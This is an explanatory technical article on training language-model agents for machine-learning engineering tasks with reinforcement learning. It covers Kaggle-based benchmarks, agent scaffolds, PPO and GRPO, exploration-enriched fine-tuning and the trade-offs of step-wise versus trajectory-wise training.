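# Training language-model agents with reinforcement learning on machine-learning engineering tasks

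## Background: ML engineering agents and how reinforcement learning trains them

A machine-learning (ML) engineering agent is a language model that writes code to train other models, runs the code, reads the output and tries again. Its tasks resemble a data scientist's everyday work, such as predicting house prices from a table, sorting photographs of whales or grading essays. Most developers of these agents left the language model's weights unchanged and worked on the prompts and surrounding software. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained the language model itself with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The reward comes from the agent's own experiments, for instance the accuracy of the model it has just trained.

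### One task, step by step

Many of the tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Each competition provides a description, training data with the right answers, test data without them, and a metric for scoring predictions. Competitors upload a file of predictions for the test data, and a leaderboard ranks the competitors by score.

In one competition, Denoising Dirty Documents, entrants write a program that cleans up images of stained and wrinkled pages. Entries are scored by root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical gap between a pixel's predicted and true brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better. *ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of its trained agent's log on this task. The agent starts from a short working script that trains a small image-to-image neural network. By the seventh step, it has changed the learning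 rate (how far each training update moves the network's weights), lengthened the training and swapped the optimizer (the routine that makes those updates). The new optimizer lowers the RMSE on held-back validation images from 0.0884 to 0.0838.

The agent then proposes to cut the learning rate tenfold, reasoning that smaller updates will reach a better solution. This takes two actions. First, the agent describes the edit in English, a second language model changes the file, and the environment returns the altered lines. Then the agent runs the script, and the environment returns the loss after each of ten passes over the data and a final score of 0.2621, about three times worse than before. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so the new rate was probably too low for ten passes. The agent records a similar diagnosis and restores the previous learning rate.

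Many runs never produce a score. The code may crash on a missing import, run out of GPU memory or exceed a time limit. It may also finish without errors but write a file with the wrong columns, which the grader rejects. A file that the grader can score is called a valid submission, and weaker agents often fail to produce one.

### Benchmarks and what they measure

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) contains 13 tasks, ranging from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, to recent research problems. The agent can read and write files, execute scripts and inspect the output. Each task comes with a baseline solution, and the agent succeeds if it improves on the baseline by at least 10%. The best agent at the time succeeded in 37.5% of cases on average, with 100% on some old, well-known datasets and 0% on some recent Kaggle challenges that may not have been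 in the model's training data. *FML-bench* (2025) later objected that most of the tasks are single-file scripts, which real projects rarely are. Liu and colleagues later used the MLAgentBench environment to both train and test their agent.

The most common benchmark is OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024), which contains 75 Kaggle competitions selected from 5,673 finished ones. Each includes the description, the data, code that grades a submission locally and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret. In those cases, *MLE-bench* uses part of the public training data, usually a tenth, as a new test set. Comparisons with the human leaderboard are therefore approximate. During a run, the agent can check whether its submission file is valid, but the check doesn't return a score.

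The main metric is the medal rate, which is the share of tasks on which the agent's score would have won a Kaggle medal. The medal threshold depends on the size of the competition. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% if 1,000 or more teams entered, but only in the top 40% if fewer than 250 did. Papers usually also report two less demanding measures, which are the share of tasks with a valid submission and the share on which the agent beats the median human.

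Running all 75 competitions is expensive, and much of the training research reports results on a subset called MLE-bench Lite. Its 22 competitions are those that Chan and colleagues judged an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution for in under two hours, not counting the time to train models. The Lite data take up 158 gigabytes, compared with 3.3 terabytes for the full set, according to slides by Chan and colleagues. With only 22 tasks, each is worth about 4.5 percentage points, so a lucky result on one competition can look like progress. *FML-bench* objects that MLE-bench rewards data handling and correct file formats, which may draw attention away from understanding of machine learning itself.

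*MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents an environment designed with training in mind, with more than 200 Kaggle tasks, 150 for training and 50 for evaluation. By default the agent has five actions: request information about the task, validate code (a light check that also lets the agent look at the data), execute code for a full graded submission, retrieve its own history, and reset. When code fails, the environment returns the error message.

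As the reward they chose a score called HumanRank. If a submission would take position $p$ on a leaderboard of $N$ entries, its score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{p}{N}$$

so position 300 out of 1,000 gives 0.7. Kaggle keeps a public and a private leaderboard, and the final HumanRank is the average of the scores on the two. The attraction for reinforcement learning is that climbing from position 800 to position 600 raises the reward, whereas a medal count would stay at zero. Qiang and colleagues took 68 of their tasks from MLE-bench, so anybody who trains on one benchmark and tests on the other has to check for overlap.

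### Scaffolds

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, prompts the model, runs the code it writes, keeps the history and determines what goes into the next prompt.

ReAct, a name that joins "reasoning" and "acting", is the simplest of the common scaffolds. *ReAct* (2022) expanded the model's set of actions $A$ to $A \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, so that the model can write a thought before it acts. A thought changes nothing in the environment, but it stays in the prompt and influences later choices. The scaffold appends every action and result to a transcript, which eventually fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once.

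Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat the task as a search through scripts. Each complete script $s$ has a score $h(s)$, such as its validation accuracy, and the goal is the script with the highest score:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s} h(s)$$

AIDE stores every script as a node in a tree and chooses its next step by a fixed rule. It drafts new scripts until it has enough starting points, tries to repair a broken script a limited number of times, and otherwise asks the model for one change to the best working script. The prompt contains that script and a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the whole transcript. In the version that *SpecBench* (2026) tests, the model receives only the path from the root to the best node.

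On the denoising task, the two designs would differ at step eight. In a ReAct-style loop, the model itself has to identify 0.2621 as a bad result and undo its change. AIDE would keep the bad script in its tree but would normally start the next improvement from the 0.0838 version, regardless of the model's assessment.

Differences between scaffolds can outweigh differences between models. In 2024 Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in several scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold, and 0.8% with the scaffold from MLAgentBench. This was partly because agents in the two weaker scaffolds tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until 24 hours had passed or the tree had 500 nodes. GPT-4o is long out of date, but a tenfold gap from the scaffold alone is a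 good reason to distrust comparisons between models run in different scaffolds.

### The loop as a decision process

Reinforcement learning needs this loop in a standard form. Liu and colleagues write it as a Markov decision process, a description of step-by-step choice in terms of states, actions and the rule that leads from one state to the next. The state is what the agent sees before it acts:

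$$s_t = \left(x,\ (a_i, f_i)_{i<t}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the task description, $a_i$ is an action and $f_i$ is the feedback that followed it, for every step $i$ before the current step $t$. Just before the agent restores its learning rate, for example, the state contains the task, every earlier edit and the score of 0.2621. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. A trajectory $\tau$ is one whole attempt, from the task description to the last step, and a rollout means letting the policy act in order to collect such experience. Training searches for the weights that maximise the expected reward:

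$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

Research groups define an action differently. Liu and colleagues count a single file operation, edit or run as one action and allow at most 15 per attempt. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, mostly use a one-step version in which the policy reads the problem and writes a plan and an entire program as one action. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, let the policy take up to 20 steps in a ReAct scaffold and compute the reward only when the attempt ends.

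### From imitation to reinforcement

Training often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which needs no reward. A stronger model works through the tasks, and the smaller one learns to imitate the recorded trajectories $\mathcal{D}$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}}\ \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Lowering this loss raises the probability of each recorded action in the state where the stronger model took it. Unless someone filters the data first, the stronger model's mistakes count as much as its successes.

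The policy gradient brings in the reward. It gives the direction in which to move the weights so that expected reward rises:

$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The new term $\hat{A}$ is the advantage, which is the action's reward minus the reward expected in that state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If every advantage were 1 and the trajectories came from the stronger model, this would be the SFT update. The method differentiates only the policy's probabilities, so it works even though a Kaggle grader or a crashed script can't be differentiated.

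Large updates are risky, because the experience came from the old policy and is a poor guide to a very different new one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far each update moves. It compares the new and old probabilities of the same token (a word or piece of a word) through the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ and maximises

$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

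With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of +1, the expression stops growing once the token is 1.2 times as probable as before, so there is no gain from raising its probability further. If the advantage is −1, there is no gain from lowering the probability below 0.8 of its old value. PPO usually also trains a critic, a second network that estimates the expected reward, and subtracts this estimate when computing advantages. Liu and colleagues use PPO in this form.

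Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhou and colleagues use, does without the critic. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose two of a group's four attempts earn 0 and the other two earn 0.5. The mean is 0.25, and every reward is 0.25 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.25. The failed attempts get $(0 - 0.25)/0.25 = -1$ and the others get $(0.5 - 0.25)/0.25 = +1$. GRPO then applies the same clipping as PPO, sometimes with an added penalty for drifting from a reference model (Zhou and colleagues switch that penalty off).

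If all four attempts crash and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task, however many hours of computing went into it. Rewards of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.01 would give the same advantages as the example above, so a trivial edge counts as much as a large one when the group splits the same way. All the text that the policy wrote during an attempt shares that attempt's advantage, while the environment's own output is left out of the loss. If a winning attempt included a wasted detour, like the one with the learning rate, training reinforces the detour too, and only averaging over many attempts can correct this.

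Both methods assume that experience is on-policy, meaning the current version of the policy produced it, or close to on-policy. Experience from another model or an older version of the policy is off-policy. Staying on-policy requires running new experiments for every update.

### Why train the model at all

Training an agent this way takes much more work than prompting a stronger model. Yang and colleagues justify the effort by pointing out that a frozen model does not change its behaviour with experience. They ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AIDE scaffold for days on a leaf-classification task, and its best solution improved only slightly.

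Agents with frozen weights can do better when given more time or more attempts. In the 2024 tests by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% with 24 hours per competition to 11.8% with 100 hours. The rate for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with the best of eight. But these gains come from more searching on the current task, and the model starts the next task unchanged. Some scaffolds retrieve notes from earlier tasks, which can partly compensate, but the model's weights still don't change.

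Liu and colleagues also argue for training on the basis of cost. They estimate that their agent, which uses a 7-billion-parameter model, cost \$322.81 to produce: \$214.47 for example trajectories from GPT-4o-mini, \$79.20 for SFT and \$29.14 for reinforcement learning. They divided this total by the saving per attempt over larger prompted models and found that the agent breaks even after 1,518 to 4,262 attempts, depending on the model and scaffold. Training therefore makes economic sense mainly for someone who will run thousands of attempts. These figures use 2025 prices, and the break-even point would shift if the prompted models' prices changed.

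### Three obstacles

Liu and colleagues name three obstacles to training ML engineering agents this way: limited exploration, slow experience collection and complex reward design.

Limited exploration means that agents tend to propose the same few changes in every attempt at a task, often small code edits. Reinforcement learning can only raise the probability of actions that the policy samples. If all the attempts in a GRPO group adjust the learning rate, the update will favor better learning rates over worse ones. Adding rotated copies of the training images gets no reward, good or bad, because no attempt includes it.

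Experience arrives slowly because an ML experiment can take minutes or hours. Zhou and colleagues express the running time for one task in one update as a product:

$$\text{attempts} \times \text{steps per attempt} \times \text{time per run}$$

If each step takes 200 seconds, close to the average run time measured on ordinary tasks, 8 attempts of 20 steps take 32,000 seconds, or almost 9 hours, of sandbox time for a single task in a single update. A sandbox is the isolated machine that runs the agent's code. Running the 8 attempts in parallel requires eight times the hardware and still takes 4,000 seconds, over an hour, because the steps within an attempt must run in sequence. This is an upper limit, since attempts can stop early and some steps don't train a model. Over 100 updates, the number that Zhou and colleagues use, the waiting alone could reach four and a half days.

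Agents that fix ordinary software get feedback much faster, because unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a piece of code behaves as intended, finish in seconds. At 2 seconds a step, the same 8 attempts would need a little over 5 minutes of sandbox time, or 40 seconds if run in parallel.

Reward design is complex because an update needs a single number, but the environment returns many kinds of output. Some metrics should go down and others up, and their scales differ widely. The new optimizer in the denoising task reduced the error by 0.0046, while the error on another task in the same set of logs is 18,678. Many steps return no score, only a crash, a memory failure, a timeout or a list of files. The designer has to decide whether a crash is worse than a working script that triples the error, and whether the agent should be penalized for running out of memory.

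## Teaching the agent varied actions before reinforcement learning

Because reinforcement learning can't reward what the policy never samples, the starting policy limits what training is likely to find. ML-Agent's reinforcement learning stage uses 10,000 saved states. If the policy samples one action in each, an action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 comes up about ten times, enough for training to pick up on it if it works. An action with a probability of 1 in 100,000 will probably never come up:

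$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90$$

Rewarding one action also affects similar actions to some extent. For example, rewarding one way of distorting the training images probably makes similar distortions more likely. But rewards don't push the policy towards a kind of change that none of its samples resemble. Liu and colleagues therefore try to make the policy's actions more varied before reinforcement learning, in a stage they call exploration-enriched fine-tuning.

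### How the fine-tuning works

In this stage, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first receives a task description and a working script and proposes at least 100 changes that might improve the score. The changes fall into three categories: data (for example, blending pairs of training images), model (adding layers) and learning (switching the optimizer).

Many of these ideas will be near-duplicates, so the next step filters them. An embedding model converts each idea into a vector, a list of numbers, with similar ideas placed close together. Liu and colleagues describe the filter in two ways. In one description, they keep the ten ideas with the largest average distance from all the others. In the other, they use farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the idea farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen.

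The two filters can give different results. Suppose 90 of 100 ideas concern the learning rate and the other 10 concern rare classes. The first filter would keep only the 10 ideas about rare classes, because each is far from the 90 about the learning rate. Farthest-point sampling would take one idea from each group before it took a second from either.

Neither distance measures variety precisely. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, had three people rate how much each of 300 agent solutions differed from earlier ones in the same run. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with distance to the nearest earlier solution and at 0.50 with average distance. These results support farthest-point sampling, though they may not apply to one-line ideas because the people rated full solutions with code.

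To start a trajectory, Liu and colleagues pick one to three of the categories at random, shuffle them and draw one idea from each. They add these ideas to the problem description and ask a GPT-4o-mini agent to try them first. The agent then continues on its own for up to 15 steps or 30 minutes. With ten ideas per category, each task has 1,330 possible combinations (30 single ideas, 300 pairs and 1,000 triples). The 10,000 trajectories cover nine tasks, or about 1,100 per task, so most of the larger combinations appear once or not at all. The tasks, such as spotting cacti in aerial photographs, are simple, use small datasets and run quickly.

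Finally, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, learns to imitate the trajectories through ordinary SFT. This can transfer variety because the imitation loss is lowest when the student copies the frequencies in its data. If the examples' opening moves are spread evenly over thirty ideas, the student will learn to open with each about one time in thirty. The student's training prompts must leave out the suggested ideas, or it will learn to carry out suggestions rather than come up with ideas itself.

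The ideas are conventional. One published pool of ten includes tuning the optimizer's momentum, changing the batch size and adding convolutional layers. It also includes visualizing the network's learned features, which wouldn't improve the score by itself. The ideas guide only the first steps of each trajectory, so later steps reflect GPT-4o-mini's usual behavior.

### What the ablations measure

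Liu and colleagues measure success by relative gain, the improvement over the script that the agent started with:

$$\Delta_r = \beta\,\frac{p_{\text{avg}} - p_{\text{init}}}{p_{\text{init}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{init}}$ is the starting script's score, $p_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's mean score over eight attempts, and $\beta$ is 1 or −1 so that a positive result always means improvement. They average this over three tasks the agent saw in training (held-in) and ten it did not (held-out).

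With fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, the agent improved on the starting scripts by 18.01% on held-in tasks and 15.91% on held-out tasks. Without fine-tuning, it did 0.66% worse than the starting scripts on held-in tasks and 6.20% worse on held-out tasks. Fine-tuning alone produced almost no gain on held-out tasks, so the improvement there required both stages.

Two tasks account for almost four fifths of the total gain across the ten held-out tasks. The gain was 52.38% on denoising documents and about 73% (calculated from the average) on identifying whales. On six of the other eight tasks, it was below 2%. I therefore think the ablation is good evidence that the stage matters, but weak evidence of how much.

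Liu and colleagues also applied the same reinforcement learning to four starting models. Their own fine-tuned model gained 18% on held-in tasks and 16% on held-out tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained to follow instructions, gained 13% on held-in tasks but lost 12% on held-out ones. The plain Qwen2.5-7B got worse overall.

The fourth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, never produced a valid action. Its developers had trained it to imitate the long reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and it kept writing that kind of text instead. Every invalid action earns a reward of zero, so reinforcement learning had no better action to reinforce.

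### Format or variety?

This failure shows that the agent learns much more than variety during fine-tuning. At each step, it must write a reflection, an updated research plan, a fact check and a thought, then name an available tool and give its inputs as valid JSON, a strict data format. A model trained on 10,000 correct examples has an obvious advantage over one trained on none, even if every example uses the same idea.

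The experiments lack a control model trained to imitate 10,000 trajectories from the same teacher on the same tasks, but without the suggested ideas. Of the four starting models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes closest because it can follow the format well enough to improve on familiar tasks. But it differs from the fine-tuned model in more than the variety of its actions, since it was not trained on examples of the tools in use or of the teacher's way of working through a task.

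Another comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that the written format itself has a large effect. Using the same pool of ideas, they trained one agent to write the reflection, plan and other reasoning before each action, and another to give only the action and its inputs. The average gain on held-in tasks was 18.0% with the reasoning and 9.5% without it. On the nine held-out tasks with published figures, the average gains were 9.6% and 4.1%.

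Liu and colleagues measure variety directly only once. They used a language-processing tool to extract the verb and noun from each of 100 edit instructions, then counted how many different nouns went with each verb. The fine-tuned model used more nouns per verb than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This measure is crude because "increase the batch size", "increase the epochs" and "increase the dropout" count as three nouns, although all three are small adjustments to a setting, while replacing a neural network with decision trees adds only one. The comparison also uses the same untuned model as before, so it can't separate the effect of the suggested ideas from the effect of imitating GPT-4o-mini.

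### Fine-tuning without suggested ideas

Zhou and colleagues' work is a useful comparison because they fine-tuned on trajectories without a pool of ideas to vary them. They had Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet work through 60 Kaggle tasks and trained three sizes of Qwen3 to imitate it. They then ran GRPO on small synthetic tasks, starting from both the fine-tuned and the original models. The table shows the results on the 22 MLE-bench Lite tasks.

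| Model size | Valid submissions, RL only | Valid submissions, SFT then RL | Medal rate, RL only | Medal rate, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.6% | 90.9% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 14B | 77.3% | 95.5% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| 30B | 100.0% | 90.9% | 27.3% | 27.3% |

With supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model made valid submissions on six more tasks but won no additional medals. The 14-billion-parameter model made valid submissions on four more tasks and won one more medal. The largest model made valid submissions on every task without SFT and on two fewer tasks with SFT, but with SFT it beat the median human on ten tasks instead of eight. Differences of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance.

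Neither SFT nor reinforcement learning alone made the 8B model reliable at submitting valid files. The original model submitted a valid file on 15 tasks, the SFT model on 16, the RL-only model on 14 and the model with both stages on 20. Zhou and colleagues suggest that during reinforcement learning, small models learn aggressive strategies that do not always produce a usable file. The 8B model's valid submission rate swung between 10% and 80% during training, while the 30B model's rose quickly to nearly 100% and stayed there.

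These results make it likely that some of ML-Agent's improvement comes from reliability too. They also show that a fine-tuning stage isn't always necessary. Reinforcement learning alone raised the 8B model's medal rate from 13.6% to 22.7%, whereas Liu and colleagues' agent got worse without fine-tuning. Qwen3 models are newer than Qwen2.5 models and could probably write code and call tools well enough to earn some reward from the start.

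Imitation can also make a model dependent on one format. After SFT, the 30B model's valid submission rate on MLE-Dojo fell from 71.0% to 17.7% in the benchmark's own scaffold, which the SFT examples didn't include.

### Do varied ideas lead to better results?

The case for exploration-enriched fine-tuning would be stronger if other evidence showed that agents with more varied ideas do better. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, looked for such a link in 11,000 trajectories on MLE-bench, from six language models in two scaffolds. They took the first five solutions that an agent drafted for each task, recorded the type of model that each draft proposed to train, and computed the Shannon entropy of the resulting distribution:

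$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of drafts that use model type $k$. An agent that always proposes the same type scores 0, and one that splits its drafts equally among four types scores 2. Across runs, entropy had a correlation of 0.57 with the medal rate.

The runs formed two clusters, however, with OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss models in the stronger one. A more capable model may know more techniques and also write better code, which would produce the correlation even if variety had no effect. The results in *FML-bench* also support this explanation. Scaffolds that explored more tended to do better when the language model was fixed, but variety no longer determined which model did best when the scaffold was fixed.

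Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore kept the model the same (DeepSeek-R1) and changed the prompt to ask for similar ideas instead of different ones. Performance fell, which is the best evidence here that variety itself helps. But they also removed an instruction that asked for simple solutions in the first draft and advanced ones in the last two, so some of the drop may have come from less ambitious drafts.

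A good idea is also of limited use to an agent that can't carry it out. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) gave GPT-4o extra ideas in the MLAgentBench scaffold, which Liu and colleagues also use. Some ideas came from another AI system, and others from published papers and top competitors' reports. Neither kind consistently improved the results.

In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address this by splitting the work between two models. One writes the code and can ask for help, and the other only proposes what to try next. On 22 easier tasks, the coding agent scored 69.7 out of 100 alone and 80.1 with ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they replaced every idea with a fixed message to keep improving the solution, the agent scored 75.0, so about half the benefit came from encouragement to continue. Fine-tuning ML-Agent on a teacher's trajectories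 may also teach this persistence, in addition to variety.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to propose ideas, rewarding it whenever an idea raised the score. On 51 held-out tasks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the code, the average score rose from 53.2 to 58.4. The share of ideas about feature engineering (building more informative inputs from the raw data) grew from 13.4% to 20.9%, while the share about the training procedure fell from 32.4% to 27.5%. Overall variety across the six categories barely changed, with the same entropy formula giving 2.31 before training and 2.34 after. The starting policy mattered because about one in seven of the untrained model's ideas already involved feature engineering, so reinforcement learning had plenty of examples to reward.

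Bhushan and colleagues found much less benefit from novelty. They tracked agents on ten Kaggle tasks and compared each change in a solution's novelty with the change in its score. The correlation was −0.02 for GPT-5 in the AIDE scaffold and 0.06 for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5's solutions also differed more from the human solutions than gold medalists' did, with average novelty ratings of 1.42 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 4, but only 21% of its runs would have won a medal.

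This contradicts Audran-Reiss and colleagues less than it seems to. Bhushan and colleagues tested whether an unusual step helps immediately, and most don't. Five different first drafts can still be useful if four of them fail, because the agent can build on the fifth. Similarly, with GRPO, a single unusual attempt that beats the rest of its group is enough to make such attempts more likely. But if all the unusual attempts score worse than a routine change to the learning rate, the update makes them less likely.

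## Training on single steps from saved states

In step-wise RL, Liu and colleagues save states from the middle of earlier attempts, let the policy take only one action from each, and reward that action immediately. In trajectory-wise RL, the agent plays out a whole attempt before each update. If each step takes 200 seconds, cutting eight 20-step attempts to one step each reduces the sandbox time for one task from 32,000 seconds to 1,600. If the eight steps run in parallel, the wait is 200 seconds.

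The saved states come from the 10,000 trajectories that GPT-4o-mini produced for fine-tuning. A state might contain the description of an image-classification task, six earlier actions with their results, and a script that reaches 70% accuracy. The policy proposes the seventh action, perhaps switching to a new optimizer, and the environment runs it. Training then moves on to an unrelated state, often from another task. Because the policy chooses its own action instead of imitating GPT-4o-mini's, it can receive a higher reward than GPT-4o-mini did.

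### From whole attempts to single steps

The derivation starts from the trajectory objective, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$. The reward of an attempt is the sum of its steps' rewards, and the probability of an attempt is a product:

$$P(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the environment's response leads to the next state. To isolate the reward at step $t$, sum over everything else that could happen. Later events can't change that reward, and their probabilities add up to 1. Earlier events matter only through the state they lead to. If $d_t^{\pi_\theta}(s)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$, then

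$$J(\theta) = \sum_t \sum_{s} d_t^{\pi_\theta}(s) \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s, a)$$

So far this is exact. The expensive part is $d_t^{\pi_\theta}$, because the only way to sample from it is to play out attempts, and every update changes it. Liu and colleagues replace it with $d^{\pi_e}$, the distribution of states in the expert's trajectories, which never changes:

$$J_{\text{step}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_e},\ a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[R(s, a)\right]$$

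An appendix to *ML-Agent* sets $J$ equal to $J_{\text{step}}$, but the formula still uses the policy's own state distribution. Drawing states from the expert instead is an approximation that the equation doesn't justify.

The gradients show what the approximation gives up:

$$\nabla J = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t^{\pi_\theta},\ a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q_t(s,a)\right]$$

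$$\nabla J_{\text{step}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_e},\ a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\right]$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected reward from this step and all later ones. Step-wise RL changes both the states the policy trains on and how much of this reward counts. The second difference would remain even if the expert visited the same states as the policy.

### Can the expert's states stand in for the policy's?

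Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the substitution. Early in training, the policy handles the environment's format badly and would not reach useful states. Once it has learned the format, the set of states it reaches changes only slightly between updates.

The first reason is weak for the paper's own agent, which had already been fine-tuned to imitate 10,000 trajectories in this format before reinforcement learning began. It applies better to a model without that fine-tuning, but training from the expert's states wasn't enough for such a model, which ended up with worse results than the starting scripts.

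The second reason is plausible for a short run with a low learning rate. But it supports saving states from the policy itself at the start of training, and doesn't show that another model's states are a good substitute, particularly when that model's prompt included suggested ideas and the policy's does not. Fine-tuning makes the two models more similar, though Liu and colleagues report no measurement of how similar. The second reason also becomes weaker as the agent improves, because a much better agent would reach scripts that GPT-4o-mini never wrote.

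Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, work out how much this kind of mismatch can cost. They train models on competitive programming, where the agent writes a program, sees one failing test and tries again. As in *ML-Agent*, the states come from saved attempts and the policy writes only the next program. Their theorem assumes that in every state the trained policy stays within a distance $\eta$ of the reference policy that produced the states. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under the step-wise objective then falls short of the best one under the full objective by at most

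$$J(\pi_1^*) - J(\pi_2^*) \le O\!\left(T\sqrt{\eta}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. The bound covers delayed rewards as well as unfamiliar states, because a policy that stays close to the reference can't do much to change which states it reaches.

If $\eta = 0.02$, a standard inequality shows that the two policies' choices differ by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$, meaning that at most 10% of the probability sits on different actions. This difference can add up with every step, so the states can differ by up to 20% by the third action. By the eleventh, the limit reaches 100% and no longer guarantees any similarity. Chen and colleagues use at most three turns in training, whereas *ML-Agent* allows 15 steps. A divergence of 0.02 is also a strict limit for an action hundreds of tokens long, because the divergence accumulates over the tokens.

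Some mismatch between the model that collected the states and the model being trained did no visible harm in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They collected states with a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B and used them to train both that version and the original model. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, the original rose from 32.3% to 38.5% and the fine-tuned version from 34.7% to 37.9%. Both models also kept improving their programs up to the eighth turn, although the training data covered only three. However, the original model was trained on states from a close relative, while *ML-Agent* uses states from an unrelated model.

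The danger for *ML-Agent* is that a 7-billion-parameter model makes mistakes that GPT-4o-mini doesn't. If each step had a 5% chance of leading somewhere unlike anything in the saved states, the chance of this happening at least once in 15 steps would be

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

How much this matters depends on whether the agent can recover from earlier mistakes. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, call a task one-step recoverable if a perfect agent can reach the correct answer from any state in a single action. Programming puzzles qualify because each turn produces a complete program whose correctness doesn't depend on earlier failures. They prove that a learner's total shortfall on such tasks grows in proportion to the number of steps. On tasks without this property, it grows with the square of that number in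 the worst case.

ML engineering only partly meets this definition. The agent can always rewrite a bad script, but it can't recover the hours of its time limit that a slow, useless run used up. The definition also refers to a perfect agent, which has nothing to learn from experiments. A real agent runs experiments to find out what works, so the results of earlier steps matter to it.

Chen and colleagues' results also show that the method depends on recoverability. They grouped problems by the share of the reference model's attempts that contained a correct program. Training raised the success rate from 30.1% to 57.4% on problems where that share was between 25% and 50%, but only from 2.1% to 7.9% where it was below 25%.

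### When an action pays off later

The second loss is credit for actions whose benefits come later. Looking through the data or reading a script doesn't raise the score, but it may lead to a much better edit two steps later. In *ML-Agent*, an error earns −1 and a valid action that edits nothing earns 0, whether or not it reveals something important.

This can even make inaction attractive. Suppose that in some state 30% of the policy's edits crash and the other 70% each earn 0.05. The expected reward for an edit is

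$$0.3 \times (-1) + 0.7 \times 0.05 = -0.265$$

If the critic has learned this value, reading a file has an advantage of 0.265, compared with 0.315 for a successful edit. The update then reinforces reading the file almost as strongly as improving the script. In a full attempt, an agent that only read files would finish with no improvement, and its total reward would reflect that.

Step-wise RL has a similar problem with changes that only work together. In the denoising example, cutting the learning rate tenfold made the score worse, but combined with longer training it might have improved the score. Step-wise RL penalizes the first change in full, regardless of what the second would have achieved.

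A common compromise credits each action with its own reward plus a discounted share of later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the first change has a reward of −0.3 and the second has a reward of 0.5, the return for the first change is −0.3 with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0$, the step-wise case. With $\gamma = 0.8$, it is $-0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = +0.1$. Any $\gamma$ above zero requires more experiments, because the agent must take further steps to get the later rewards.

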